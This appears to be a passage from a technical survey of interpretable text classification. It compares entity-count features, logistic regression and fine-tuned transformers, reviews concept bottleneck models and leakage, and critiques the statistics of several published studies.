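The readable weights of the logistic regression helped with the diagnosis. Words such as "said", "Wednesday", "featured" and "Getty" were at the top of the list, and they clearly reflect how a publisher works and have nothing to do with truth. But it could not be seen from the list that thousands of weaker words carried the same signal, or how badly the classifier would do on new topics. Finding this out required deletion tests and a different set of articles.

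Entity counts would have made the fault harder to see. Ten of the twenty words with the largest weights name weekdays, places, people or organisations. A hybrid trained on ISOT would probably have given dates a positive weight for "real", like the 0.9 in the invented news classifier, and few builders would have questioned it.

The lasting fix is to change the data. Verma suggests collecting true and false articles from the same publisher, for example by including reports that a newspaper later retracted, so that the classifier can no longer infer the label from the source.

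## Measuring what interpretability costs in accuracy

Readable weights helped expose the fault in the ISOT classifier, but a readable classifier may also mislabel more texts than a fine-tuned transformer. Published accuracy gaps range from about ten points in the transformer's favour to ten points in the readable model's favour. Some of this variation comes from real differences between tasks, and some from careless comparisons.

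### A fair comparison

Both classifiers need the same training texts, labels and test texts. The split should keep related texts together, so that passages from one book do not appear in both training and testing. Both classifiers also need comparable tuning. A builder who tries 25 settings for a logistic regression should not run the transformer once with its default settings, or the reverse. The builder should choose settings using separate development texts, because picking the version with the highest test score makes that score too optimistic.

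Accuracy also depends on chance in training. The 200 CamemBERT models trained on the RTBF articles ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, a spread as wide as many of the gaps reported below. The builder should therefore train the transformer with several seeds and report the average and range.

McNemar's test checks whether a gap between two classifiers could be due to chance in the choice of test texts. It is a paired test, which means that it uses the fact that both classifiers labelled the same texts. Suppose a transformer and a hybrid label 1,000 texts:

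| | Hybrid right | Hybrid wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer right | 800 | 90 |
| Transformer wrong | 50 | 60 |

The transformer is 89% accurate and the hybrid 85%, a gap of 4 points. The 860 texts on which both were right or both were wrong do not help to decide which is better. If the two were equally accurate, the other 140 would split about evenly. The test measures how far they depart from an even split:

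χ² = (b − c)²/(b + c) = (90 − 50)²/(90 + 50) = 11.4

Here b is the number of texts that only the transformer got right, and c is the number that only the hybrid got right. If the two classifiers were equally accurate, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about 5% of the time and 11.4 less than 0.1% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gap is 1.7 to 6.3 points. The transformer is almost certainly more accurate on texts like these, but choosing the hybrid could lower accuracy by less than 2 points or by more than 6.

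Two accuracies alone are not enough to judge a gap, because the same 4-point gap can be much weaker evidence. If the counts had been 300 and 260, the statistic would have been 2.9. With only 200 test texts and counts of 18 and 10, it would have been 2.3.

McNemar's test compares two trained models rather than two training methods, so the builder should repeat it on models trained with several random seeds. It also tests only for differences in accuracy. To compare F1, the builder can resample the test set with replacement a few thousand times, recompute both models' scores on each sample, and count how often their ranking reverses.

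The last requirement is a second test set from another source or period. Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, trained three versions of a classifier that flags hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime and self-harm in Polish texts. On texts like those used in training, the versions had macro-F1 scores of 0.911, 0.914 and 0.914. On a separate collection of prompts that ask a chatbot for harmful content, they scored 0.699, 0.656 and 0.606. The version with the lowest score on the first test had the highest score on the second, so a builder who used only the first test would have rejected it.

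*A Deep Learning Driven Text Classification Approach with Named Entity Recognition* (Sarıman, 2026) reports 93% accuracy for a support vector machine and 83% for BERT on news classification, but the comparison was flawed in several ways. BERT made only one pass through the training data. Common function words and word endings had also been removed from the texts, which may hurt a model built to read whole sentences. In the runs on the full collection, 64% of the support vector machine's test texts were about politics, the easiest category, compared with 49% of BERT's.

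Sarıman also found that BERT's accuracy rose from 80% to 83% after a filter removed texts with a high share of names. But the filter also halved the test set and changed its mix of categories. Politics texts rose from 49% to 70% of the set, while technology texts, which BERT nearly always misclassified, fell from 7% to 2%. If BERT had kept its success rate in each category from the unfiltered set, the new mix alone would have raised its accuracy to 85%, so the reported gain is no evidence that removing names helped.

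### Rudin's argument and the replies

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), rejects the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of people's ages and past convictions. She argues that on such data, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression or a short list of rules, if the data is well prepared. In one of her examples, a model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending and that needs more than 130 factors.

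Rudin also objects to the way people demonstrate the trade-off. A diagram from DARPA, the US military's research agency, shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, but it is not based on data. She asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. She also questions the use of a fixed dataset, because in practice people study the results, correct the data and train again.

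Rudin's experience came from predicting failures in New York City's power grid. The records were messy and included free-text repair tickets and cable accounts from as far back as the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Because the researchers could read the models, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly. The most accurate models were small ones with meaningful features. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes decisions might require a black box, but she had not come across such a decision.

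*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) offers a reason why readable models might often be good enough. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, so there is a good chance that at least one of them is simple. The paper cites Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the company Fair Isaac. Models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on his test sample, and his attempts to add complexity brought no improvement.

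Most researchers who have replied accept such examples but doubt that they generalize to every task. In *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a trade-off exists when none of the accurate models is interpretable, and its size is the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable one. Whether a trade-off exists depends on the task.

*Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (2020) treats interpretability as a restriction on the models that training may choose from, and shows that the restriction can lower accuracy, raise it or leave it unchanged. A restricted model can't fit the training data better than the best unrestricted one, but it can do better on new data because it is less likely to fit chance patterns in a small training set. Suppose the best possible interpretable model has a 10% error rate and the best possible model of any kind has 7%. With 500 training texts, fitting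 chance patterns might raise these rates to 12% and 13%, so the interpretable model does better. With 50,000 texts, the rates might be 10.2% and 7.5%, so it does worse. The paper also notes that finding a good model under such a restriction can take more computation.

The evidence from outside text classification is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 biological and pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were more accurate, but the loss of accuracy from using a readable one was limited. A study of policy decisions found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) maintains that readable models generally lose no accuracy, even on fixed datasets. According to *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024), Rudin's argument still allows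 that finding an equally accurate readable model may take time, effort and expert knowledge.

Rudin's claim depends on having meaningful features, which someone has to construct from raw text. If those features are only entity counts, logistic regression may do as well as any other model that sees only those counts, as Rudin would predict, and still do much worse than a transformer that reads the whole text. A fair test of her claim on text therefore needs the best readable features people can devise, not just the easiest to extract.

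### Entity counts in LinguaSynth

LinguaSynth, the logistic regression built by Zhang and Mo, allows a direct test of entity counts. Its basic inputs are word weights, which are higher for words that are frequent in a text and rare in the whole collection. Zhang and Mo then added the shares of nine entity types, word classes such as noun and verb, and embeddings, in various combinations. These are the accuracies on 7,532 test posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection with 20 topics:

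| Other inputs | Without entity counts | With entity counts |
|---|---|---|
| Word weights | 82.16% | 81.03% |
| Word weights and word classes | 81.86% | 82.00% |
| Word weights and embeddings | 84.47% | 84.60% |
| Word weights, embeddings and word classes | 84.81% | 84.78% |

Adding entity counts to the word weights lowered accuracy by 1.13 points, which means about 85 more misclassified posts. In the other three rows, the effect was between −0.03 and 0.14 points, which is about ten posts at most and could easily be chance. The most accurate version, at 84.89%, used word weights, embeddings and pairs of word classes, but no entity features. Zhang and Mo nevertheless describe entity signals as essential for telling topics apart.

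Zhang and Mo had some reason to expect a benefit from entity counts, which had raised the accuracy of the word weights from 89.4% to 90.0% on the development posts. The standard test posts are later than the training posts, and every version lost several points on them. Zhang and Mo suspect overfitting, meaning that the model had learned patterns peculiar to the training posts. The entity counts may also add little because the word weights already include the names themselves.

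LinguaSynth's reported 3.32% improvement over word weights is relative. The absolute gain is 2.73 points, to 84.89%. This slightly overstates the improvement, because 84.89% is the highest of many test scores. The version that did best on the development posts scored 84.41% on the test, a gain of 2.25 points. Zhang and Mo present the results as a challenge to deep learning, but they did not run a transformer on the same posts, so their table doesn't show how much accuracy LinguaSynth loses by being readable.

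The gain came from inputs without clear meanings, which also weakens the claim that the model is fully interpretable. Adding the 600 unnamed embedding coordinates raised accuracy by 2.31 points. The remaining 0.42 points came from pairs of word classes, but Zhang and Mo compressed these into 1,500 mixtures, which have no simple names either. Restricting the model to inputs with clear meanings leaves only the word weights, which reach 82.16% accuracy.

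### Word weights against fine-tuned transformers

Three comparisons from 2026 did include transformers. None of their simpler models used entity counts, but the results show what a transformer gains over models that mainly count words. All the scores are F1 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Word-based model | Fine-tuned transformer | Transformer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity of diplomatic cables | 87.0 | 89.3 | 2.4 |
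| Polish safety labels, familiar texts | 86.8 | 91.1 | 4.3 |
| Polish safety labels, new prompts | 46.2 | 49.6 | 3.4 |
| Reviews of banking apps | 80.4 | 79.3 | −1.1 |

In *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026) trained six classifiers to recognise sensitive documents among 16,000 US diplomatic cables. BERT did best. The best word-based model was a linear support vector machine, which gives every word its own weight and is as easy to interpret as a logistic regression. RoBERTa scored only 86.5, further below BERT than the support vector machine was. The transformers processed at most 256 tokens of each cable, while the median sensitive cable had 276 words, so BERT's lead might have been larger with the full text.

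Zainab and colleagues give a 95% interval of 3.55 to 5.14 points for BERT's lead over the support vector machine. In their main table, however, BERT leads by 2.4 points of F1 and 2.8 of accuracy. Both figures fall below that interval, so the significance test seems to be based on a different set of results.

Zainab and colleagues' work on the data is more convincing. Many cables contained traces of the official label, such as "(S)" for "secret" at the start of a paragraph. With these markings, a logistic regression was 99% accurate, so a transformer could hardly have done better, and choosing the more readable model would have seemed to sacrifice almost no accuracy. Without the markings, the logistic regression was 86.3% accurate. They then checked the highest-weighted words for any remaining markings. Rudin's point about reading a model and correcting the data applies here, although the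 correction lowered the measured accuracy.

In the Polish comparison, Górski and colleagues tested a logistic regression whose inputs were words, pairs of words, and fragments of three to five letters. On familiar texts, its macro-F1 was 4.3 points below that of HerBERT, a Polish version of BERT, and they conclude that the task depends largely on vocabulary. On the new prompts, the macro-F1 gap narrowed to 3.4 points, but the gap in micro-F1, which is calculated from the pooled decisions for all five categories, widened from 7.6 to 13.6 points.

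Neither trend is reliable. Crime is a correct label for 97% of the new prompts, so micro-F1 mostly measures how often a classifier flags crime. A classifier that labeled every prompt as crime and nothing else would score 91, far above both models. Macro-F1 gives vulgarity the same weight as crime, although the test contains only a handful of vulgar prompts. The thresholds, the probabilities above which a classifier assigns a label, matter even more. HerBERT scores 49.6 with thresholds chosen on familiar texts and 69.9 with thresholds chosen on some of the new prompts. That difference is about six times the gap between the two models, although the second set of thresholds is useless in practice because it flags crime in every harmless text.

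In the third comparison, the simpler models were more accurate than the fine-tuned transformer. Molla, Fahim and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Model Approach to English-Bangla Sentiment Classification of Government Mobile Banking App*, classified reviews of four Bangladeshi banking apps as positive, neutral or negative. The most accurate model was a random forest, at 81.5%. A random forest is hard to interpret because it combines the votes of many decision trees, but a linear support vector machine, which is easier to interpret, was nearly as accurate, at 80.9%. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, reached 76.9% after fine-tuning.

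The transformer was at a large disadvantage because it was trained on 1,200 reviews and the other models on 2,957. Its training sample also had equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative reviews, while the test set kept their natural proportions. This mismatch may explain why the transformer fell further behind in accuracy than in F1.

The figures in Molla and colleagues' paper imply that the random forest was significantly more accurate than the fine-tuned transformer under McNemar's test, which compares accuracies. They describe the differences from the transformer as not significant because the F1 scores are so close. On 1,131 test reviews, the random forest made about 209 mistakes and the transformer about 261. If they never made the same mistake, exactly one of them would be right on 470 reviews, and the statistic would be 52²/470 = 5.8. Any shared mistakes would make it larger,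 so it must exceed 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. The random forest was therefore more accurate than this particular transformer, but the two had unequal training data, so the comparison can't show which method is better.

### SLITE

SLITE, the entailment classifier from *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, is 96% accurate when it only has to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first or contradicts it. RoBERTa, a transformer, is only slightly more accurate at 98%, but SLITE makes about twice as many mistakes. The RoBERTa figure comes from an earlier paper, so there is no paired test of the two models.

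The "entities" in eight of SLITE's 17 features are nouns and verbs with their modifiers, such as "young player", "throw" and "red ball", rather than names, so most are closer to noun phrases. The dataset's sentences also avoid complicated names by design. SLITE is therefore good evidence for carefully designed linguistic features, but it provides almost no evidence for named-entity features.

Even entities in this broader sense add little to accuracy on the two-class task. Removing the eight entity features lowers accuracy from 95.8% to 95.7%, a difference of two pairs out of 2,116, because the single-word features carry nearly the same information. The entity features matter more when the classifier must also recognise neutral pairs, in which the second sentence neither follows from the first nor contradicts it. On that task, removing them lowers SLITE's accuracy from 82.8% to 80.9%.

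Readable features can help trace a mistake to its likely cause. SLITE wrongly predicted, with a probability of 0.995, that "A woman in a red dress is playing an instrument" follows from a sentence in which she is putting the instrument away. The feature scores pointed to a likely cause, a link between "instrument" and "playing" in ConceptNet, the database of word relations that SLITE uses. A builder can correct such a link. Other features are harder to use in an explanation. One measures the entropy of a table of word similarities after certain rows and columns have been removed. A person can recompute it, but it would mean nothing to most people reading an explanation of a decision.

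SLITE also adapted better to a change in the labels. Other researchers had relabelled the data according to stricter logical criteria. After training on the new labels, BERT scored 88.3% and SLITE 85.0% on pairs whose label had stayed the same. On pairs whose label had changed, SLITE scored 50.8% and BERT 29.4%. The paper attributes this to BERT's tendency to learn the quirks of its training labels. But 50.8% is a poor result, and the changed pairs are probably the most debatable ones.

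### What features add to a language model

Features can also supplement a language model, which may make it more accurate. *What Differentiates Educational Literature?* (Bird, 2024) classified passages from books by the stage of English schooling they suit. A small neural network using linguistic features, including counts of eleven entity types, had an F1 of 0.392. ELECTRA, a transformer of BERT's size, scored 0.713. Combining the two raised the score to 0.996.

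The combined model's jump to 99.7% accuracy is suspicious, because the feature network was right on only 40% of the passages and ELECTRA on 71%. If their mistakes were independent, at least one of them would be right on about 83%. A combined model can exceed that figure by using more information than the two labels, but 99.7% is still hard to explain. The 20,000 passages came from at most 384 books, an average of at least 50 per book, and every passage took its label from its book. Bird describes dividing the passages into training and test sets but doesn't mention keeping all of a book's passages in the same set. If books were split between the sets, a classifier could recognise a book by its style or characters and assign the label it had learned for that book. If the combined model's data was also divided differently from the data used to fine-tune ELECTRA, some of its test passages would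 have been in ELECTRA's training data. Bird did not test the entity counts separately, so even a sound result would not show what they added.

*Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* used the same seven-part division of the data for all its models. The models predict human ratings from 0 to 6, so the paper reports the typical size of the error (the root mean squared error) instead of accuracy. For summaries, a linear regression with 20 linguistic features, none of them about entities, had an error of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for the best language model. For translations, the errors were 1.03 and 0.97. The readable model's error was therefore about 0.05 points higher.

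Adding the features to the language model helped in most settings, but the more accurate hybrid was usually the less readable one. The hybrid with a linear layer, which gives every feature its own weight, beat the language model alone in only two of six settings, compared with five for the hybrid with a support vector machine, which does not provide such weights. The support vector machine hybrid reduced the error in predicting the overall quality of summaries from 0.95 to 0.89, but both hybrids made predictions of overall translation quality worse.

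Some of the support vector machine's advantage may not come from the features. It trained on six sevenths of the data, while the language model trained on five sevenths and used another seventh to decide when to stop training. The study does not report results for a support vector machine with the embedding alone, which would have separated the effect of the features from the effect of the method.

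### When the gap grows or shrinks

The accuracy gap depends strongly on the amount of training data. A linear model with 20 features has little capacity to fit noise, which helps on a dataset of about a hundred rated texts. A transformer has millions of parameters, but it has already learned about language in pretraining, so it can also do well on small datasets. The number of texts it needs to become more accurate than the hybrid varies. A builder can look for that number by training both classifiers on 10%, 30% and 100% of the labelled texts. If the transformer is still improving at 100% while the hybrid has levelled off, more labels will probably widen the gap.

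The gap also depends on how far single words determine the label. Topics, insults and threats have distinctive vocabularies, so word weights do well on them. News and opinion share much of their vocabulary, and on the RTBF articles the best transformer led the best readable model by 7 points. A builder can estimate the role of word order by shuffling the words of every text and training the transformer again. If its score hardly falls, a readable model based on words should come close. A sharp fall means that the readable model needs features for relations between words, as in SLITE, and that entity counts are unlikely to be enough.

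The accuracy gap can widen or narrow on new kinds of text. When the RTBF models classified articles from *Le Soir*, the transformer's lead grew from 7 points to about 10. On ISOT articles about unfamiliar topics, the linear classifier lost less accuracy than DistilBERT did. The change depends on whether the cues each model learned still hold in the new texts. Entity counts don't depend on particular names, but the number of names in a news item may still vary between newspapers.

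## Using learned or model-written concepts in place of entity features

Entity types are few and fixed, and many labels depend on other properties of the text. The comment "What a load of rubbish!" contains no person, organisation, place or date, so a classifier that uses only entity counts has no basis for deciding whether it is abusive. It would need features such as "insults someone" or "dismisses an idea". Researchers call these features concepts, and a classifier that predicts labels only from concepts is called a concept bottleneck model.

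### From text to concepts to label

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes the general design. A concept encoder, which for text is usually a language model, gives each concept a score between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that the concept is present. A label predictor then computes the label from these scores. Training minimises

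label error + λ × concept error

where the concept error measures how far the scores are from the concept values supplied with the training texts, and λ sets how much this matters.

Suppose a news classifier has three concepts and gives the running example about Reuters and Apple these invented scores:

| Concept | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | | −0.5 |
| Reports an event | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
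| Attributes a claim to a source | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Expresses the writer's judgement | 0.1 | −2.5 | −0.25 |
| Logit for "news" | | | 1.4 |

The probability of "news" is 0.80. The classifier that used entity counts mislabelled "Apple and Reuters disgraced themselves in Dublin on Monday" as news. If the encoder gives this sentence scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, the logit is 0.4 and the label is still "news". But an editor can see that 0.2 is too low for the writer's judgement and set it to 1. The logit then falls to −1.6, the probability of "news" falls to 0.17, and the label changes to "opinion". This kind of correction is called an intervention. An editor could also correct an entity count, but that would not have helped here, because the counts were right.

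Interventions also test the model. If correcting the concept scores on many texts doesn't raise accuracy, the label predictor is not using the concepts as people understand them.

Concepts can have more than two values. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (2023), the concept "Food" in a restaurant review can be positive, negative or unknown.

### Concepts defined by people

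In *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models*, Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues (2025) classified hate speech and replies to it using adjectives chosen by social scientists, such as "derogatory" and "defamatory". They asked a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, whether each adjective described the text, and scored the adjective by the probability that the answer would begin with "yes". This avoids the random variation of sampled answers.

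Their classifier's macro-F1 averaged 0.685 over five datasets, compared with 0.713 for the best fine-tuned transformer. It scored higher than the transformer on two datasets but almost 12 points lower on one that sorts replies to hate speech into seven kinds, where the adjectives apparently left out much of the relevant information.

This classifier passes the adjective scores through a hidden layer of neurons, so no adjective has a fixed weight, although Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues call it fully transparent. They also ran a logistic regression on the same scores, which gives each adjective one readable weight. Its five results average 0.670, 1.5 points below the hidden-layer classifier. Adding a transformer's embedding to the hidden-layer classifier raised its average to 0.696, but also let information reach the prediction without passing through the adjective scores.

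### Concepts written by a language model

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes Text Bottleneck Models, in which a language model proposes the concepts and assigns each text a value for each one. A linear layer then computes the label from these values. No person has to write or label concepts, but the method needs a great many queries to the language model. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* that labelling 560,000 texts with 476 concepts would take more than 266 million queries, with a separate query for each concept in each text.

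CB-LLM uses ChatGPT only to write the concepts for each class, 216 in all for the four topics of AG News. A sentence-embedding model scores how similar each text is to each concept, and RoBERTa, with an added concept layer, learns to reproduce these scores. A final linear layer computes the label. On AG News, this version was 90.1% accurate, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa.

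Other methods address the quality of the concept values or the need for labelled data. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) estimates how reliable a language model's concept labels are and accounts for this in training. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) use a small language model to add concepts one at a time until the set covers what the task needs. In *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification*, Zheng, Liu and Chen (2026) classify texts by their similarity to concepts when only a few labelled examples exist.

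### Features refined over several rounds

A language model's first list of concepts may suit the task badly. In *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) therefore had Claude Haiku 4.5 revise its list up to 15 times. In each round, Claude answered ten yes-or-no questions about every training text, and a logistic regression learned to predict the label from the answers. Claude then received the classifier's mistakes, how often each feature occurred in each class, and how much accuracy changed when that feature was removed. It kept the useful features and proposed replacements for the rest.

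They tested this on AG News, on online comments labelled with seven emotions, and on credit records written out as text:

| Test accuracy | First list | Refined list | Same model labelling directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotions | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

Refinement did not help on AG News. Butler and colleagues think this is because the four topics are easy to tell apart and the first list already covered the differences. But each dataset had only 500 examples, with 100 in each test split, so a difference of 1.4 points is about one text per split. Even the gain of 3.7 points on credit risk could be due to chance.

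The comparison with direct labelling on AG News is more informative. The same language model scored seven or eight points lower when it could give only ten yes-or-no answers instead of a label. The study did not include a fine-tuned transformer.

Refinement also made some features harder to check. On the emotion task, it replaced "Presence of exclamation marks" with "Presence of concrete threat or aggressive action framing". The new feature separates anger from other emotions better, but two readers may disagree about whether a text has it. One feature for AG News was whether a text contains sports terminology, including the names of athletes and leagues, which is close to the label "Sports" itself. The logistic regression is readable, but much of the classification happens inside the language model when it checks whether a text has the feature.

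### Leakage

A concept score can carry information unrelated to the concept's name. Suppose every text in a collection names a place, so the true value of "names a place" is always 1, but the encoder gives all news items a score of 0.9 and all opinion pieces 0.7. A reader would take both scores as "yes". With a weight of 20 and a constant of −16, though, the label predictor turns 0.9 into a logit of 2 and 0.7 into a logit of −2, so it labels every text correctly as news or opinion using a concept that is unrelated to the label.

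This is called leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga defines it using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. A concept leaks information about the label if

I(score; label) > I(true concept value; label)

If the two labels are equally common in the example, the left side is 1 bit and the right side is 0. A score can also leak information about another concept, which makes interventions unpredictable because changing the score may also remove information about that other concept.

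*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a partial remedy, which is to round every score to 0 or 1 before predicting the label. In the example, both scores would become 1, which would remove the hidden information. An encoder could still pass on the label by wrongly giving opinion pieces a 0, but anyone who compared the scores with the texts would notice.

CB-LLM's full training procedure deliberately adds label information to the concept scores. For each training text, Sun and colleagues set the target scores of all concepts written for other classes to zero. A business article about a football club then has a target of 0 for every sports concept, including those that describe it correctly. This step raised accuracy on AG News from 90.1% to 94.5%. The step doesn't use the test labels, so the accuracy figure is sound. Sun and colleagues say it corrects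 wrong scores, and it surely does correct some, but a concept such as "mentions a team" now means something closer to "is a sports article that mentions a team". They also asked people which of two models' explanations was better and called this a test of faithfulness, although it measures plausibility.

To detect leakage, a builder can train one label predictor on the encoder's scores and another on true concept values. If the predictor trained on the scores has a higher F1, the scores contain information about the label beyond the concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports this comparison for image classifiers. One method leaked heavily on one dataset but not on another, so a builder can't rely on a result published for a different dataset.

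A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four kinds of image classifier, and the one with almost no leakage predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concept scores contain almost no hidden information because the classifier does not use them to predict the label.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is acceptable and even necessary, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list for classifying animals lacks "scales", a classifier that uses only the listed concepts will be poor at recognising reptiles. In an experiment with bird photographs, shrinking the list lowered accuracy most in the models that allowed the least leakage. Leakage can make up for missing concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga calls it benign if the model still responds properly when people correct its concepts.

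Critics of leakage argue that it prevents a reader from fully reconstructing a decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that an incomplete list of concepts causes this problem with or without leakage. That reply is less convincing for someone who has to explain a disputed label. A bottleneck that passes on only true concept values may make more mistakes, but a reader can recompute each one. With leakage, the explanation omits part of the reason for a label even when the label is correct.

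### Accurate predictions from meaningless concepts

In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) replaced the concepts of image classifiers with terms from Roman law and with random strings such as "hboxpfschan". Some of these classifiers were still more than 85% accurate on a task with 100 classes.

The cause was that both steps were linear. Suppose the concept scores are c = Ah, where h is the embedding and A is a table of weights, and the logit is u·c. Then

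z = u·(Ah) = (Aᵀu)·h

This is an ordinary linear classifier on the embedding, so the concept layer has only rearranged its weights. The same is true of a text classifier that runs logistic regression directly on similarity scores, if each score is the product of a text embedding and a fixed concept embedding. CB-LLM avoids this exact problem by setting negative concept scores to zero, which makes the calculation non-linear.

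Tapli and colleagues also added a non-linear step, and with it, using random strings as concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. They conclude that predictions now have to pass through the concepts. But their figures imply that accuracy with random strings was still about 60%, while guessing among 100 classes would give 1%. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) also reports that bottlenecks trained on random words do much better than chance. A builder can run this control on a text classifier by retraining it with unrelated words in place of the concepts, since the accuracy that remains can't come from the concepts' meaning.

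With relevant concepts, the non-linear classifier was 82.3% accurate, compared with 91.3% for a linear classifier on the same embeddings. Training the non-linear classifier to imitate the linear one's outputs, a technique called distillation, raised its accuracy to 85.5%. On a harder task of recognising places, the non-linear classifier was 33.6% accurate without distillation and 35.4% with it, compared with 47.3% for the linear classifier.

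The accuracy gap between the bottleneck and the linear classifier depends strongly on the models used. With a better image encoder and a better model for scoring the concepts, the bottleneck reached 96.1% on the task with 100 classes, compared with 96.6% for the linear classifier. Leakage can also close the gap, so this result does not show that interpretability lowers accuracy by only half a point. Tapli and colleagues say that the distilled classifiers still need to be tested for leakage.

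### Learning the dimensions first and naming them afterwards

A builder can also let training find useful dimensions and name them later. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) attaches a small network to each layer of a transformer. This network converts each token's vector into a short list of values (56 per layer in the RoBERTa-based models), and a learned gate can weaken each value. The method then combines the values of all tokens into one list per layer. Training penalises using many dimensions at once and having dimensions that duplicate each other.

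The label predictor sees only these lists. Each dimension adds

support = layer weight × value × classifier weight

to a label's logit. For example, a dimension with a value of 3, a layer weight of 0.2 and a classifier weight of 1.5 adds 0.9. The transformer's own vectors continue from layer to layer unchanged, so the method restricts what reaches the final step without making the rest of the network readable.

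Ranjbar and colleagues compared the end-to-end version with ordinary fine-tuning, using ModernBERT for toxicity and RoBERTa for the other tasks:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary fine-tuning | Gated concept adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | F1 | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| AG News | Accuracy | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| GoEmotions, 28 emotions | Macro-F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 |

Performance fell slightly on the first two tasks and much more on GoEmotions, especially for rare labels. F1 fell by 0.124 on average for the eight emotions with fewer than 100 test examples, but only by 0.029 for the two most frequent. Those eight emotions account for more than half of the total drop. F1 for embarrassment fell from 0.492 to 0.290. Some of these figures are unreliable because they are based on very few test examples, only six in the case of grief.

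The narrow layers, or training them together with the encoder, seem more likely to have caused the loss than the penalties meant to make the dimensions readable. A version with the same layers but without the penalties had a macro-F1 of 0.451, slightly lower than the 0.459 with them. When Ranjbar and colleagues first fine-tuned RoBERTa in the usual way, then froze it and trained only the added parts, macro-F1 on GoEmotions recovered to 0.509 and accuracy on AG News rose to 95.1%.

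### Used dimensions and wrong names

Ranjbar and colleagues tested whether the predictions depended on the dimensions by setting the ten with the most support to zero. This lowered the probability of "toxic" by 0.35 on average for toxic comments that the model had recognised. Removing ten random dimensions lowered it by 0.003.

The large drop shows that the label predictor uses these dimensions, but the comparison with random ones is an easy test to pass. The support score is each dimension's own contribution to the logit, so removing the dimensions with the highest scores should lower the logit. Only about 22 of several hundred dimensions were clearly active for a typical comment, and removing an inactive one changes almost nothing. On GoEmotions, the gap between removing the highest-scoring dimensions and removing random ones was larger without the penalties than with them (0.37 compared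 with 0.28), although the dimensions overlapped more without them.

The test also cannot show that the names are right, because the calculation doesn't use them. If the "insult" dimension were renamed "weather", the drop would still be 0.35. Language models generate the names after training, from the phrases on which each dimension is strongest.

Ranjbar and colleagues checked the names separately. Automated reviewers compared 300 names with the phrases and example texts behind each one and fully accepted 65%. One dimension for AG News was called "Politics", although most of its evidence concerned injuries and sport, including Manchester United and the Champions League. An explanation that used this name for an article about football would be misleading even if the dimension had determined the label. Since the reviewers were language models, a builder who plans to show such names to readers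 should have people check a sample.

Unnamed or badly named dimensions can help correct a model. Ranjbar and colleagues trained multipliers for the toxicity dimensions to make the model less sensitive to which group a comment mentions. They didn't have to identify which dimensions responded to the groups. The average change in the logit after swapping the group fell from 0.45 to 0.24, while F1 fell from 0.708 to 0.698.

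### Comparison with entity features

| Feature | Who defines it | Who computes it | Can a person check it against the text? | What can bypass it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity count | People | An entity recogniser | Yes, by counting the names | Nothing if used alone, or an embedding added beside it |
| Concept defined by people | People, such as the social scientists who chose the adjectives | Usually a language model | Often, though readers may disagree | Leakage through the scores, or an added embedding |
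| Concept written by a model | A language model | A language model or an embedding model | A yes-or-no answer often, a similarity score hardly | Leakage, especially if the concept restates the label |
| Dimension named afterwards | Training | Layers attached to the transformer | Only through a name that may be wrong | Nothing bypasses the dimensions, but they can carry any information |

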